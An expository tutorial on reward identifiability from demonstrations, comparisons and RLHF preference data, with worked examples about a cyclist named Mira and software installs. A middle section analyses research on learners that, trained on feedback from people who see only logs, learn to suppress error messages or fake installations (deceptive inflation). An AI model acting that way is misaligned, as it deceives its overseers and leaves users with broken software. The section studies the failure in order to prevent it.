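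With unlimited questions, the friend learns exactly how often Mira prefers one trajectory to the other in each pair. The log odds of her preference equal the difference between the two returns, so every such difference is point-identified. How precisely these differences determine the reward depends on which trajectories the friend asks about.

Suppose the friend asks Mira only about complete mornings. Skalse and colleagues prove that Mira's answers then determine her reward up to potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and up to the rewards for events that can never happen. So the friend still cannot tell whether Mira gets 0.9 for riding through the park, or 0.4 for arriving there and 0.5 for the ride.

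If the friend can also ask about fragments of a trajectory, the answers determine the reward of every possible step exactly, because Mira can compare a single step with an empty fragment, which has a return of zero. She prefers arriving in the park to the empty fragment 59.9% of the time if arriving is worth 0.4, and 50% of the time if it is worth 0. With the full reward, the friend could have predicted which line Mira would take after the tram and the ferry swapped destinations.

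### Why noise can be more informative than a ranking

If Mira always chooses the trajectory with the higher return, her friend learns only the order of the returns, as with the lunches. Skalse and colleagues show that, for complete trajectories, this order stays the same under the same kind of potential shaping or when all rewards are multiplied by a positive constant. They do not rule out other changes that would also preserve it. For fragments, the result depends on the environment. In some environments, only the scale of the rewards remains unknown. In others, her friend cannot detect any change that preserves the order of the individual rewards and keeps zeros at zero.

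The distances between the returns matter as soon as chance is involved. Suppose that on Sundays Mira can ride along the lake, through the woods or around the industrial estate, with returns x ≥ y ≥ z between 0 and 1. A new path leads to the lake if a bridge is open and to the estate if it is shut, and each happens half the time. Should she take the new path or ride through the woods? The new path's lead is

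(x + z)/2 − y = ½[(x − y) − (y − z)]

It is −0.5 if the returns are (1, 1, 0) and 0.5 if they are (1, 0, 0). Both sets of returns fit the ranking, so the friend's best option is to toss a coin, which limits Mira's expected regret to 0.25.

If Mira instead prefers the lake to the woods 60% of the time and the woods to the estate 55% of the time, then x − y is 0.405 and y − z is 0.201. The new path is better by 0.102, so she should take it.

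The friend could also learn the distances by asking about gambles, much as Amin and Singh did with lotteries. If Mira answers without noise, the friend finds that she values the woods as much as a gamble with a 33.1% chance of the lake and a 66.9% chance of the estate. According to Skalse and colleagues, error-free preferences over all gambles determine the reward up to its scale, potential shaping and impossible events. The new path's lead depends on the scale and is at most 0.169, its value if the lake is worth 1 and the estate 0.

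| What the friend knows | Lead of the new path | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free ranking of the three rides | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Error-free ranking of all gambles on them | above 0, up to 0.169 | 0 |
| Rates of 60% and 55%, noise level unknown | above 0, up to 0.169 | 0 |
| Rates of 60% and 55%, noise level 1 | 0.102 | 0 |

The two middle rows are the same because an unknown noise level also leaves only the scale open.

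Noise in Mira's choices tells the friend more than the order of the rides only if the error rate depends on the distance between their returns. If Mira got mixed up in one comparison out of ten, however far apart the rides were, the friend would see a rate of 90% for every pair and learn only the order. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise, and on having enough data to know each rate exactly. The friend can decide about the new path with less information. If the friend knows only that Mira chooses more consistently when the distance is larger, and that the same rule applies to every pair, then rates of 60% for x over y and 55% for y over z are enough to show that x − y is larger than y − z.

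Unlike demonstrations, error-free comparisons are not always enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues note that comparisons can fail to do so when the environment is random.

### Judging a fragment by its rewards or by its decisions

Asking about fragments is powerful in theory, but it is not obvious how people judge them. If the friend shows Mira a clip that ends at the park gate, she may well think of the ride to come. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two clips of a fast car. In the first, the car is heading for a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the second, it escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher *partial return*, the sum of rewards within the clip, because the scrape lowers the reward and the crash into the wall has not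 happened yet. Nearly all earlier work on learning from comparisons had assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return.

Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons based on partial return can fail to identify an optimal policy in three situations. One is when the labels contain no noise. For example, suppose a safe action brings 0, while a risky one brings a loss of 10 or a win, with equal probability. A labeller ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, whether the win is worth 11 or 9. But the risky action is worth 0.5 on average if the win is worth 11, and −0.5 if it is worth 9.

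Even without chance, comparisons of single steps can fail to determine which route is better. Suppose that one can leave a building directly, with a reward of −1, or by a detour of two steps. The detour is better if each of its steps has a reward of −0.4, and the direct exit is better if each has a reward of −0.6. In both cases, a labeller who compares single steps without noise prefers a step of the detour to the direct exit.

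The second failure concerns tasks that can end early, and it occurs even with noise. Knox and colleagues compare only clips of equal length, so adding a constant to the reward of every step changes both partial returns by the same amount and leaves preferences unchanged. But the constant can change which behaviour is best. An agent in a maze should reach the exit as fast as possible if each step earns −1, but should never leave if each step earns +1. In their experiments, the partial-return model performed catastrophically on such tasks unless they added a correction. This is compatible with the result of Skalse and colleagues for noisy comparisons of fragments, because that result also allows fragments of different lengths.

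Third, single-step clips contain no information about the discount factor γ. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or 1.5 one step later. Waiting is better if γ is above 2/3. Comparisons of single steps can determine both rewards, but the comparisons would be the same for any γ. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the learner knows the discount factor.

As an alternative, Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge the decisions in a clip. They define a clip's regret as the sum, over its steps, of how much each action falls short of the best one:

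regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

where V*(s) is the expected return from state s under optimal behaviour, and Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards. The probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is then

1 / (1 + e^(regret₁ − regret₂))

The doomed car has high regret because it made a bad decision. In the gamble, someone who judges by regret prefers the risky action if a win is worth 11, even when the clip shows it losing. If a win is worth 9, she prefers the safe action, even when the clip of the risky action shows a win.

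This model always identifies the optimal policies, with or without noise, even if the discount factor is unknown. A clip's regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every action in the clip is optimal. The clips that nobody ever ranks below another therefore contain only optimal actions, and together they show which actions are optimal in each state.

But the optimal policies don't determine the reward. Without noise, a win worth 10.1 and a win worth 20 lead to the same labels, so the labels don't show how much better the risky action is. If the labeller judges single steps with a known level of noise, her labels show how far each action falls short of the best. Watching a Boltzmann-rational expert reveals the same thing, so these labels can't detect potential shaping either. After the tram and the ferry swapped destinations, they would be no more useful to Mira's friend than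 watching Mira had been. Comparisons based on partial return would settle the friend's choice after the swap if they included fragments of different lengths. Which kind of judgement is more informative therefore depends on what the friend wants to do with the reward.

The regret model also requires labellers who can recognise optimal behaviour and who value a good decision above a lucky result. In 2022, Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from online workers in a simulated delivery task. The regret model predicted the workers' answers better than partial return did, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies.

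The two models agree if both trajectories start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. The optimal value V* of the starting state then appears in both regrets and cancels, leaving only the returns. Two chatbot answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if each answer ends the episode.

### Answers to the same prompt

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual setup for chatbots. The prompt x is the state, the answer y is the action, and a *reward model* learns to assign a number r(x, y) to each pair. Many methods treat prompts as independent of each other, so nothing follows the answer and the discount factor doesn't matter. Labellers see one prompt with two answers, and the probability that they prefer y to y′ depends only on r(x, y) − r(x, y′). Adding a number c(x) to the rewards of all answers to a prompt has no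 effect on this difference:

[r(x, y) + c(x)] − [r(x, y′) + c(x)] = r(x, y) − r(x, y′)

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that the number can be different for every prompt. It plays the role of a potential in the starting state. This potential had to be the same everywhere when the friend compared mornings from different starting places, but labellers never compare answers across prompts, so each prompt can have its own.

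Suppose a chatbot gives two soup recipes, A and B, and two answers to a question about income tax, C and D. Labellers prefer A to B 60% of the time and C to D 70% of the time, so A's reward is 0.405 higher than B's and C's is 0.847 higher than D's. Comparing these differences across prompts is useful because it shows that picking the better answer matters more for the tax question. But the differences don't determine whether A is better than C. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, A's reward is between 0.405 and 1 and C's is between 0.847 and 1, so A − C can be anything from −0.595 to 0.153. Without limits on the rewards, A − C could be any number.

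Within a prompt, labellers do not need to compare every pair. If they compare A with B and B with a third recipe E, adding the two differences gives A − E. If no chain of comparisons links two groups of recipes, each group has its own unknown constant, as two separate prompts do.

Training does not usually need these constants. Liu and colleagues give the standard objective, in which the chatbot's policy π maximises the expected reward minus τ times its divergence from a reference policy, normally the chatbot before this stage of training. The divergence measures how far the two sets of answer probabilities are apart, and the penalty stops the chatbot from drifting too far in pursuit of an imperfect reward. The best policy for each prompt is

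π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c(x) to the rewards multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/τ), which cancels. If the chatbot originally gave recipes A and B equally often and τ is 0.5, the odds of A become e^(0.405/0.5) = 2.25, or 69.2%. They would be the same if both recipes were worth 5 more.

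The constants are also harmless when the chatbot cannot adapt to each prompt separately. They change every policy's average reward by the same amount, the average of c(x) over all prompts, because the chatbot does not choose which prompts it gets. *Direct preference optimisation*, a popular method that trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on the same cancellation. It solves the formula for r(x, y), which leaves an unknown term τ ln Z(x) that cancels in the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt.

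Problems arise when someone compares rewards across prompts. Suppose an operator wants to withhold every answer worth less than 0.5. From the comparisons, the operator knows that tax answer C is worth at least 0.847 and can be given, while D is worth at most 0.153 and must be withheld. But recipe A could be worth anything from 0.405 to 1, and recipe B anything from 0 to 0.595, so the operator cannot tell whether to withhold either recipe.

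### Qualities that occur together

Even the difference between two answers to the same prompt can be unknown if the answers are of a new kind. Labellers see only a tiny fraction of all possible answers, and a reward model has to generalise from features such as truthfulness or length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar study a simple case in which the reward is a weighted sum of two qualities:

r = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂

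Here z₁ could be how truthful an answer is and z₂ how closely it follows the instructions. If one answer leads by δ₁ in truthfulness and by δ₂ in following instructions, its lead in reward is

αδ₁ + (1 − α)δ₂ = δ₂ + α(δ₁ − δ₂)

Suppose the two qualities are perfectly correlated and vary equally, so that δ₁ = δ₂ in every pair. The weight α then disappears from the formula, and any weight from 0 to 1 fits the data, however many comparisons there are. The choice of weight doesn't affect predictions as long as future answers follow the same pattern. But if one answer is more truthful by 1 and follows the instructions less closely by 1, its lead is 2α − 1, which can be anything from −1 to 1. If the true weight is 0.25, the lead is −0.5 and people prefer the more truthful answer 37.8% of the time. The reward model could predict any rate from 26.9% to 73.1% and still fit its data.

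Any correlation ρ below 1 between δ₁ and δ₂ is enough to identify α with unlimited data, but the amount needed in practice may be very large. If δ₁ and δ₂ follow normal distributions with equal variance, they have opposite signs in a fraction ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π of pairs. This is 50% for ρ = 0, 30% for ρ = 0.6 and 14% for ρ = 0.9. Liu and colleagues give a formula for the statistical information in a comparison. In this case, the information about α is proportional to (δ₁ − δ₂)², which averages 2(1 − ρ) if each variance is 1. A correlation of 0.9 therefore requires about ten times as many comparisons as a correlation of 0, and no number is enough if the correlation is 1.

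Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with real answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that has scores for both qualities. They computed each preference from the scores with α = 0.25 and trained reward models on 15,000 pairs that included only the texts and which answer was preferred. They then tested the models on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs in which each answer scored higher on one of the two qualities.

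| Correlation in the training data | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

In the full dataset, the correlation is 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the drop as a statistical problem that more data could in principle solve, and consider a perfect correlation unrealistic.

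Data collection can create a perfect correlation, though. In a dataset from Anthropic, labellers judged answers to ordinary requests by how helpful they were, and answers to provocative prompts only by how harmless they were. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version in which other researchers had filled in the missing judgements artificially. They trained three kinds of reward model on only the original combinations of prompt type and criterion, and these models got 53.5 to 54.9% of the missing judgements right, compared with 50% for guessing. When the training data contained all combinations equally often, the models got 60.0 to 63.7% right.

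Their remedy is to produce pairs of answers that differ in only one quality. If a labeller compares two answers that follow the instructions equally well but differ by 1 in truthfulness, the lead equals α. A preference rate of 56.2% would then mean that α is 0.25. Like Mira's Fridays with two lines to the pool, such pairs change one part of the reward while holding the other fixed.

One could also let labellers say they cannot decide. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, add two labels to the usual ones, "equivalent" and "incomparable". A labeller tends to choose "incomparable" when one option is better in one respect and worse in another, for example when one car drives faster but less safely than the other. In their model, the probability of each label depends on the sum of one option's leads over the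 other across all objectives, and on how much those leads vary between objectives.

Unlimited labels provably determine the sum of the objectives, but not the objectives themselves, if the comparisons are sufficiently varied and the trajectories' features are known. With two objectives, the data do not show which is which, or how large the conflict between them is. A trajectory that leads by 3 in speed and trails by 1 in safety gets the same labels as one that leads by 3 in safety and trails by 1 in speed. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the data. For example, leads of (2, −1, −1) and (1.73, −1.73, 0) both add up to 0 and have the same spread. Someone can still find a policy that maximises the sum, but someone who wants to give safety more weight than speed cannot be sure which objective to raise.

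### Confidence intervals for learned rewards

Reward models can report how uncertain they are. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four common ways of doing this. All four produce a reward r and an uncertainty u for each answer and form the interval

r − βu to r + βu

where β is a factor that the engineer chooses. Two of the methods are ensembles. They train either 20 small networks on top of a fixed language model or 8 lightly modified copies of the whole model, and take the average as r and the standard deviation as u. A third switches off random parts of a single model 20 times and measures how much the reward varies. The fourth treats the reward as a weighted sum of the language model's features and computes a probability distribution over the weights.

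The reward intervals for two answers bound how often people will prefer one to the other. If answer A has a reward of 1.0 ± 0.3 and B has 0.4 ± 0.2, A's reward exceeds B's by between 0.1 and 1.1, so the predicted rate at which people prefer A is between 52.5% and 75.0%. Because the two intervals do not overlap, the benchmark counts the prediction that people prefer A as confident.

The unknown constants can also inflate the uncertainty that an ensemble reports. Suppose one network gives answers A and B rewards of 1.0 and 0.4, and another gives them 4.0 and 3.4. Both predict the same preferences, but the standard deviation of A's reward is 2.12. To prevent this, the ensembles in *RewardUQ* include a penalty that pulls the two rewards in each training pair towards a sum of zero. Both networks would then give A a reward of 0.3 and B a reward of −0.3, so the standard deviation would be zero.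 This narrow interval is right for predicting preferences between A and B, but it does not show how A compares with an answer to another prompt, because the penalty sets the constant by convention.

The benchmark tests the intervals by checking how often confident predictions are right and wrong. It also checks *calibration*, which means, for instance, that among pairs for which the model predicts a rate of about 70%, people should prefer the first answer about 70% of the time. For the bounds, only violations count as errors, so a model that always gave 0 to 100% would have perfectly calibrated bounds. The benchmark therefore also rewards confident predictions that are correct.

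No method was consistently best. The size of the language model and whether it had already been trained to judge answers mattered most. In the two models examined most closely, the average calibration error was below 0.1 for the predictions and below 0.01 for the bounds. Larger models improved less than one might expect, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

These intervals are meant to express sampling uncertainty, so they should shrink as data accumulate, as Liu and colleagues explain for confidence intervals under standard conditions. As in the survey with missing answers, the interval for a quantity that the data do not identify behaves differently. Take the recipes and the tax answers again, with preference rates of 60% and 70% in the sample. The following intervals contain the true difference in about 95% of samples or more:

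| Comparisons of each pair | A − B | A − C |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 to 0.806 | −0.995 to 0.580 |
| 10,000 | 0.365 to 0.445 | −0.635 to 0.195 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.401 to 0.409 | −0.599 to 0.157 |
| Unlimited | 0.405 | −0.595 to 0.153 |

With more data, the interval for A − B shrinks to a point. The interval for A − C also shrinks at first, because its endpoints have to be estimated, but its width never falls below 0.747. A calibration test would not detect this limit, because it compares only answers to the same prompt and so checks only differences like A − B.

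Whether a reward model's interval reflects a lack of identification depends on how the model computes it. In the method that puts a probability distribution on the weights, the uncertainty for an answer with features z is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

The matrix H sums the information that each comparison gives about the weights, plus a constant λ on the diagonal that represents the prior assumption that the weights are small. Suppose there are only two features and 10,000 training pairs. In each pair, the two answers differ by the same amount in both features, and the square of this difference averages 1 across the pairs. Let λ be 0.1 and β be 0.5, as in *RewardUQ*. The interval is then r ± 0.005 for an answer with features (1, 1) and r ± 2.24 for one with features (1, −1). More pairs of the same kind would not change the second interval.

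So the method detects that the data contain no information about the conflict between the two features, but the margin of 2.24 comes entirely from λ. With λ = 10, the interval would be r ± 0.22, even though the comparisons would be no more informative about the weights. With the original λ, adding 100 pairs that differ by 1 in only one feature would reduce the margin from 2.24 to 0.10.

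## Feedback from a person who sees only part of what happened

Labellers often see only a video, a log or a final answer, and have to guess the rest. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a simulated robot hand from 2017 that was meant to grasp a ball. Labellers who watched it on video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses how much such feedback reveals about the reward.

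Suppose a program installs software on Mira's computer, and she sees only its log. The program can suppress error messages, so a clean log follows either a success or a hidden failure. In the model of Lang and colleagues, Mira forms a belief B(s | o), the probability that trajectory s led to observation o. She values the observation at its expected return under that belief:

V(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

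Here G(s) is the return of trajectory s, and the sum runs over all trajectories. She then compares observations according to the Bradley–Terry model, with these values in place of the returns. Her belief can be wrong, as long as its probabilities sum to 1.

In this invented example, Mira believes that a clean log means success with probability 0.8. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and a visible failure is worth 0. She prefers a clean log to one with an error 64.6% of the time, so she values the clean log at 0.6. If a success is worth s and a hidden failure f, then

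0.8s + 0.2f = 0.6, which gives s = 0.75 − 0.25f

Since f can be anything from 0 to 1, s lies between 0.5 and 0.75. The lead of success over hidden failure is

s − f = 0.75 − 1.25f

which can be anything from −0.5 to 0.75. The program's developer therefore cannot tell whether Mira would rather have working software or a failure she doesn't know about. The best estimate of the lead is 0.125, with a minimax error of 0.625. More comparisons would only measure the 0.6 more precisely. Ratings would not help either, because if Mira wrote "0.6" under every clean log, the developer would have the same equation.

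### What the beliefs hide

Lang and colleagues collect the beliefs in a matrix B, with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory. Mira's matrix is

| | Success | Hidden failure | Visible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean log | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Log with an error | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying it by the list of returns G gives the value of each log. This operation is linear, so

B(G + G′) = BG + BG′

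If BG′ is zero, Mira gives the same feedback under G + G′ as under G. Such changes G′ form the *kernel* of B. For Mira, they are the multiples of (−1, 4, 0), because 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0. For example, lowering the value of a success by 0.1 and raising the value of a hidden failure by 0.4 leaves the clean log worth 0.6.

Apart from an added constant, no other change can go unnoticed. Suppose two return functions G and G̃ lead to the same choice probabilities for every pair of observations. In the Bradley–Terry model, these probabilities fix all differences between the values of observations, so BG̃ and BG differ by the same number c everywhere. Each row of B sums to 1, so B turns a constant return of c into a constant value of c. It follows that

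B(G̃ − G − c) = 0

and G̃ − G − c is in the kernel.

The returns also have to come from a reward function. Let Γ be the matrix that adds up the discounted rewards along each trajectory. The returns it can produce form its *image*. The feasible returns are then

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in both the kernel of B and the image of Γ

Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the *ambiguity*. In Mira's case, the visible failure determines c, and the limits on returns restrict the possible G′ from a line to a segment.

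Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best.

### Assuming that the person sees everything

A developer who overlooks the hidden failures will treat 0.6 as the return of every trajectory that leaves a clean log. Suppose the program can either install the software properly, which works nine times out of ten and otherwise produces an error message, or fake the installation, which never works but always leaves a clean log. The developer values the proper installation at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and the fake one at 0.6, so she trains the program to fake it. If Mira's actual returns are 0.75 for a success and 0 for a hidden failure, she loses 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. Over the feasible set, the regret of faking ranges from 0 to 0.675.

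The developer's mistaken returns, 0.6 for both a success and a hidden failure, satisfy Mira's equation, so they remain feasible. Knowing her beliefs only reveals that other returns are feasible too. A developer who knows her beliefs and minimises the worst-case regret would have the program fake 45% of installations, which limits the expected regret to 0.303. This is an absurd way to install software, but it is all that the feedback supports. We can add the common-sense assumption that Mira likes a hidden failure no better than a visible one. Then f must be 0, s is 0.75, and the program should install properly. If returns could go down to −1, this assumption would no longer fix f, but it would still imply that a success is better than a hidden failure.

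Lang and colleagues analyse a similar program. It installs a graphics driver, worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. Success adds 10, a visible failure subtracts 5, and a hidden one subtracts 6. If the log mentions only the driver, the program may have stopped there, for a return of 1, or failed and hidden it, for a return of −5. A person who suspects a hidden failure with probability p values this log at

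(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−5) = 1 − 6p

A log with a visible failure is worth −4. When success is likely enough to justify the attempt, a learner that assumes full observation will therefore hide errors if 1 − 6p is above −4, which means p is below 5/6. The learner will leave errors visible only if the person is very suspicious.

Too much suspicion can also lead to a worse choice. In the paper's second example, the program can install NumPy, a Python package. A successful installation is worth 5 if it leaves no message and 4 if it produces a long log, which the person dislikes reading. A failure is always visible and is worth −1. Stopping is worth 0 and also leaves no message. With a 50% chance of success, the quiet installation is best, worth 2 on average compared with 1.5 for the one with the long log. But if the person believes that silence means success only 10% of the time, silence looks worth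 0.5 and the quiet installation looks worth −0.25, so the learner chooses the long log. If the person instead believes that silence means success 90% of the time, silence looks worth 4.5, and the learner doesn't attempt the installation.

Lang and colleagues name two kinds of failure. *Deceptive inflation* means that a policy looks better than a reference policy and also makes the person overestimate its return by more on average. *Overjustification* means that a policy has a lower return than the reference but makes the person underestimate it by less. They prove that at least one of these occurs whenever the learner prefers a suboptimal policy to the truly best one, provided each trajectory always produces the same observation. The reason is the identity

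apparent return − actual return = average overestimation − average underestimation

The learner's chosen policy has a higher apparent return and a lower actual return than the truly best policy. The difference, apparent return minus actual return, is therefore larger for the learner's policy, so that policy must have more overestimation or less underestimation.

Mira's estimate becomes wrong when the policy changes but her beliefs do not. If 80% of the program's clean logs came from successful installations, these logs would be worth 0.6 on average, as Mira thinks. Once the program fakes every installation, her 80% figure is out of date. Lang and colleagues prove that apparent and actual returns agree if the person knows the policy and the environment exactly and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, but they consider these conditions unrealistic.

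### When nothing stays hidden

The return function is identified up to a constant exactly when the kernel of B and the image of Γ have only zero in common. If every trajectory produces a fixed observation and two trajectories look the same, there are fewer observations than trajectories, so the kernel contains nonzero changes to the return function that don't affect the feedback. The feedback can still be sufficient if no reward function produces those changes.

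This is what happens in the NumPy example. Each trajectory has four time steps, and a program that stops spends the remaining steps in an end state. Let the rewards be x for the start, i for having installed Python, l for a failure and e for each step in the end state. Three trajectories have logs that the person cannot mistake for anything else:

stopping at once: x + 3e

trying NumPy without Python, which fails: x + l + 2e

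installing Python and then failing with NumPy: x + i + l + e

Subtracting the second from the third and adding the first gives x + i + 2e, the return of installing Python and stopping. The only other trajectory that looks the same is a quiet success. A learner that knows the person's beliefs can solve for the return of the quiet success, because it is the only unknown left in the equation for the quiet log.

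Timing can help too. Lang and colleagues give an example with two hidden states that look alike but tend to last for different lengths of time. Suppose Mira's log shows how long the installation took, and she doesn't mind waiting. She believes a clean log means success with probability 0.9 after a long run and 0.5 after a short one. With returns of 0.75 and 0, she values the two logs at 0.675 and 0.375. Subtracting the two equations gives

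(0.9 − 0.5)(s − f) = 0.675 − 0.375, so s − f = 0.75

She never sees a hidden failure, but her two degrees of trust reveal what she thinks of one.

Random noise in what the person sees may also do no harm. Suppose two outcomes have rewards of −1 and 2, and a display shows the right one two times out of three. A person who considers both outcomes equally likely beforehand values the two displays at 0 and 1. The gap between these values is a third of the true gap, so a learner given this ratio can recover the true gap by multiplying by three. Lang and colleagues show that the learner doesn't need a record of which display the person saw.

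But it isn't enough that every outcome produces a different pattern of noise. They give an example with three outcomes and three displays:

| | Display 1 | Display 2 | Display 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Outcome 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Outcome 3 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

Someone who saw enough displays of the same outcome could identify that outcome. But the third row is the average of the first two, so if the person considers all outcomes equally likely beforehand, adding 1 to the rewards of outcomes 1 and 2 and subtracting 2 from the reward of outcome 3 leaves the value of every display unchanged.

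### Using the person's beliefs

Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of learner in simulations of the two installation tasks. A simulated person supplied exact choice probabilities, so there was no sampling error. One learner treated the person as seeing everything, and the other was given the person's beliefs.

| Task and chance of success | Belief about a log with no further message | Learner that assumes full observation | Learner that knows the beliefs | Best policy |
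|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Install and show errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Installs and shows errors | Stops | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Stops | Installs quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Installs with a long log | Installs quietly | Install quietly |

A learner that knew the person's beliefs found the best policy in three cases out of four. The NumPy results follow from the theory because that task has no ambiguity. In the CUDA task, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the program was set to suppress errors, so the feedback determines only an average of the two rewards. A learner can therefore assign a high reward to success with errors suppressed and a low one to success without suppression. Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result in the second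 row to luck.

A learner that knows the person's beliefs can do worse than one that ignores them. In another example from Lang and colleagues, actions a and b look the same and c looks different. Suppose a and b are both worth 0.5 and c is worth 0.8, and the person thinks a and b equally likely. The learner that assumes full observation happens to get all three values right and chooses c. A learner that knows the beliefs might settle on rewards of 1 for a, 0 for b and 0.8 for c, which fit the feedback equally well. It will then choose a and get 0.3 less than c would have given. Minimising the worst-case regret avoids this by choosing c, whose regret is at most 0.2. Lang and colleagues suggest further research on cautious decisions of this kind.

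All this assumes that the learner has the right beliefs. If there is no ambiguity, Lang and colleagues prove that a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes an error in the returns that is at most proportional to it. The factor can be large, though. In the example with long and short runs, the developer computes

s − f = (difference between the two values) / (difference between the two beliefs)

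Suppose the developer assumes beliefs of 0.9 and 0.5, but Mira's second belief is actually 0.51. The estimated lead is then 0.731 instead of 0.75. If the developer assumes 0.9 and 0.88 and the second belief is actually 0.89, the estimate is 0.375. The assumed belief is off by 0.01 in both cases, but the error in the estimate is twenty times as large in the second case because the developer divides by 0.02 instead of 0.4.

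A bigger mistake can reverse the conclusion. If the developer assumes 0.9 and 0.5 but Mira trusts short runs completely, she values both kinds of success-looking log highly, at 0.675 and 0.75. The estimated lead becomes −0.188, so a hidden failure seems better than a success. The inferred returns, 0.656 and 0.844, lie within the limits and fit the feedback perfectly, so the developer gets no sign of the mistake.

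It may be easier to show the person more. Developers could, for instance, combine many judgements of logs, which take little effort, with a few judgements of complete records, which take more. If Mira saw the full record and judged a hidden failure to be exactly as bad as a visible one, the developer would know that f is 0 and could work out s from the clean logs.

### Beliefs about features

Nobody can write down a person's probability for every possible course of events, and people don't think that way. Lang and Forré therefore describe a belief as a short list of *features*, such as how simple a piece of code is. The return is a weighted sum of the features a trajectory really has, and the person's rating applies the same weights to the features she believes it has. A change to the weights can't be detected from her ratings if it leaves them all the same, and it is harmless if it also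 leaves all returns the same. Her ratings determine every return if the actual feature list of each possible trajectory is a linear combination of the feature lists she attributes to the examples she rates.

In one example, a person rates code for vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. She sees four pieces of code, one of which has a security hole that she misses. Because she believes none of the code is vulnerable, her ratings don't show how much vulnerabilities matter to her, and a learner could conclude that she likes them. Adding a fifth piece with a hole that she does notice solves the problem.

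Suppose valid code is worth 1 and a vulnerability −2. She rates the code whose vulnerability she missed at 1 and the code whose vulnerability she noticed at −1. A learner that knows what she noticed infers the weight of −2 from the difference between the ratings and corrects the first rating to −1. A learner that assumes she noticed both vulnerabilities finds two pieces of code with identical features but different ratings, which no weights can fit.

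The learner still has to know the person's features and beliefs. Lang and Forré relax this requirement with a model that *covers* the true one, meaning it can reproduce every combination of returns and ratings that the true model allows. The covering model is at least as ambiguous as the true one. But if the covering model has no ambiguity, any weights that fit the ratings give the correct returns, even though the learner never finds out which features the person uses.

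In one example, a robot hand moves on a two-by-two grid and can press a button. A person watching from below can see whether the hand and the button are to the left or right, but not how far away they are. If the learner allows a different reward for pressing in every arrangement, it can move reward from one arrangement to its mirror image, which looks the same from below, without changing her feedback. The ambiguity disappears if the learner assumes that mirrored and rotated arrangements have equal rewards and that only pressing matters. This restricted model can still represent hers if she doesn't care about orientation.

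For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré propose taking the features from the internal representations of a large AI model. They hope that human concepts and beliefs are weighted sums of these, as interpretability research on language models suggests. They leave the experiments to future work.

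## Mixed feedback about two driving policies: computing the interval with Rob-ReL

Each case so far has relied mainly on one kind of feedback, and a few lines of algebra were enough to find the interval. When the feedback combines a demonstration, several comparisons and some opinions about other people's behaviour, finding the interval by hand soon becomes impractical. Lazzati and Metelli wrote the algorithm Rob-ReL for such mixtures. It estimates how much a person prefers one given policy to another, and how wrong that estimate can be.

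One of the kinds of feedback it accepts, the *policy comparison*, is new with their paper. Suppose that Alice watches recordings of how two other people drive and says that she likes the second driver at least as much as the first. The constraint on her reward r is then

J¹(r) ≤ J²(r)

where J¹ and J² are the expected returns of the two drivers' policies. The drivers need not be good, and what they themselves want doesn't matter. Because Alice judges average results and not single trips, she is in effect comparing two gambles. A policy comparison can therefore answer questions that a ranking of single trips leaves open, such as whether Mira should take the new path on Sundays or ride through the woods.

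### Alice's road

The simulated road in Lazzati and Metelli's experiment has three lanes, and each stretch of lane holds a ball, a square, a triangle or nothing, which makes 12 states. A driver can steer left, keep to the lane or steer right, and a trip lasts five steps. Alice's target reward is 0.7 for a ball, 0.1 for a square, 0.2 for a triangle and 0 for nothing. The question is how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left.

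From the centre lane, where the trip starts, steering right succeeds with probability 0.7 and steering left with probability 0.6. A driver who always steers right is therefore in the right lane with probability 0.7 at the second step, 0.91 at the third, 0.973 at the fourth and 0.992 at the fifth. Multiplying such probabilities by the rewards of the items on the road gives each policy's expected return. Always steering right is better by 0.39.

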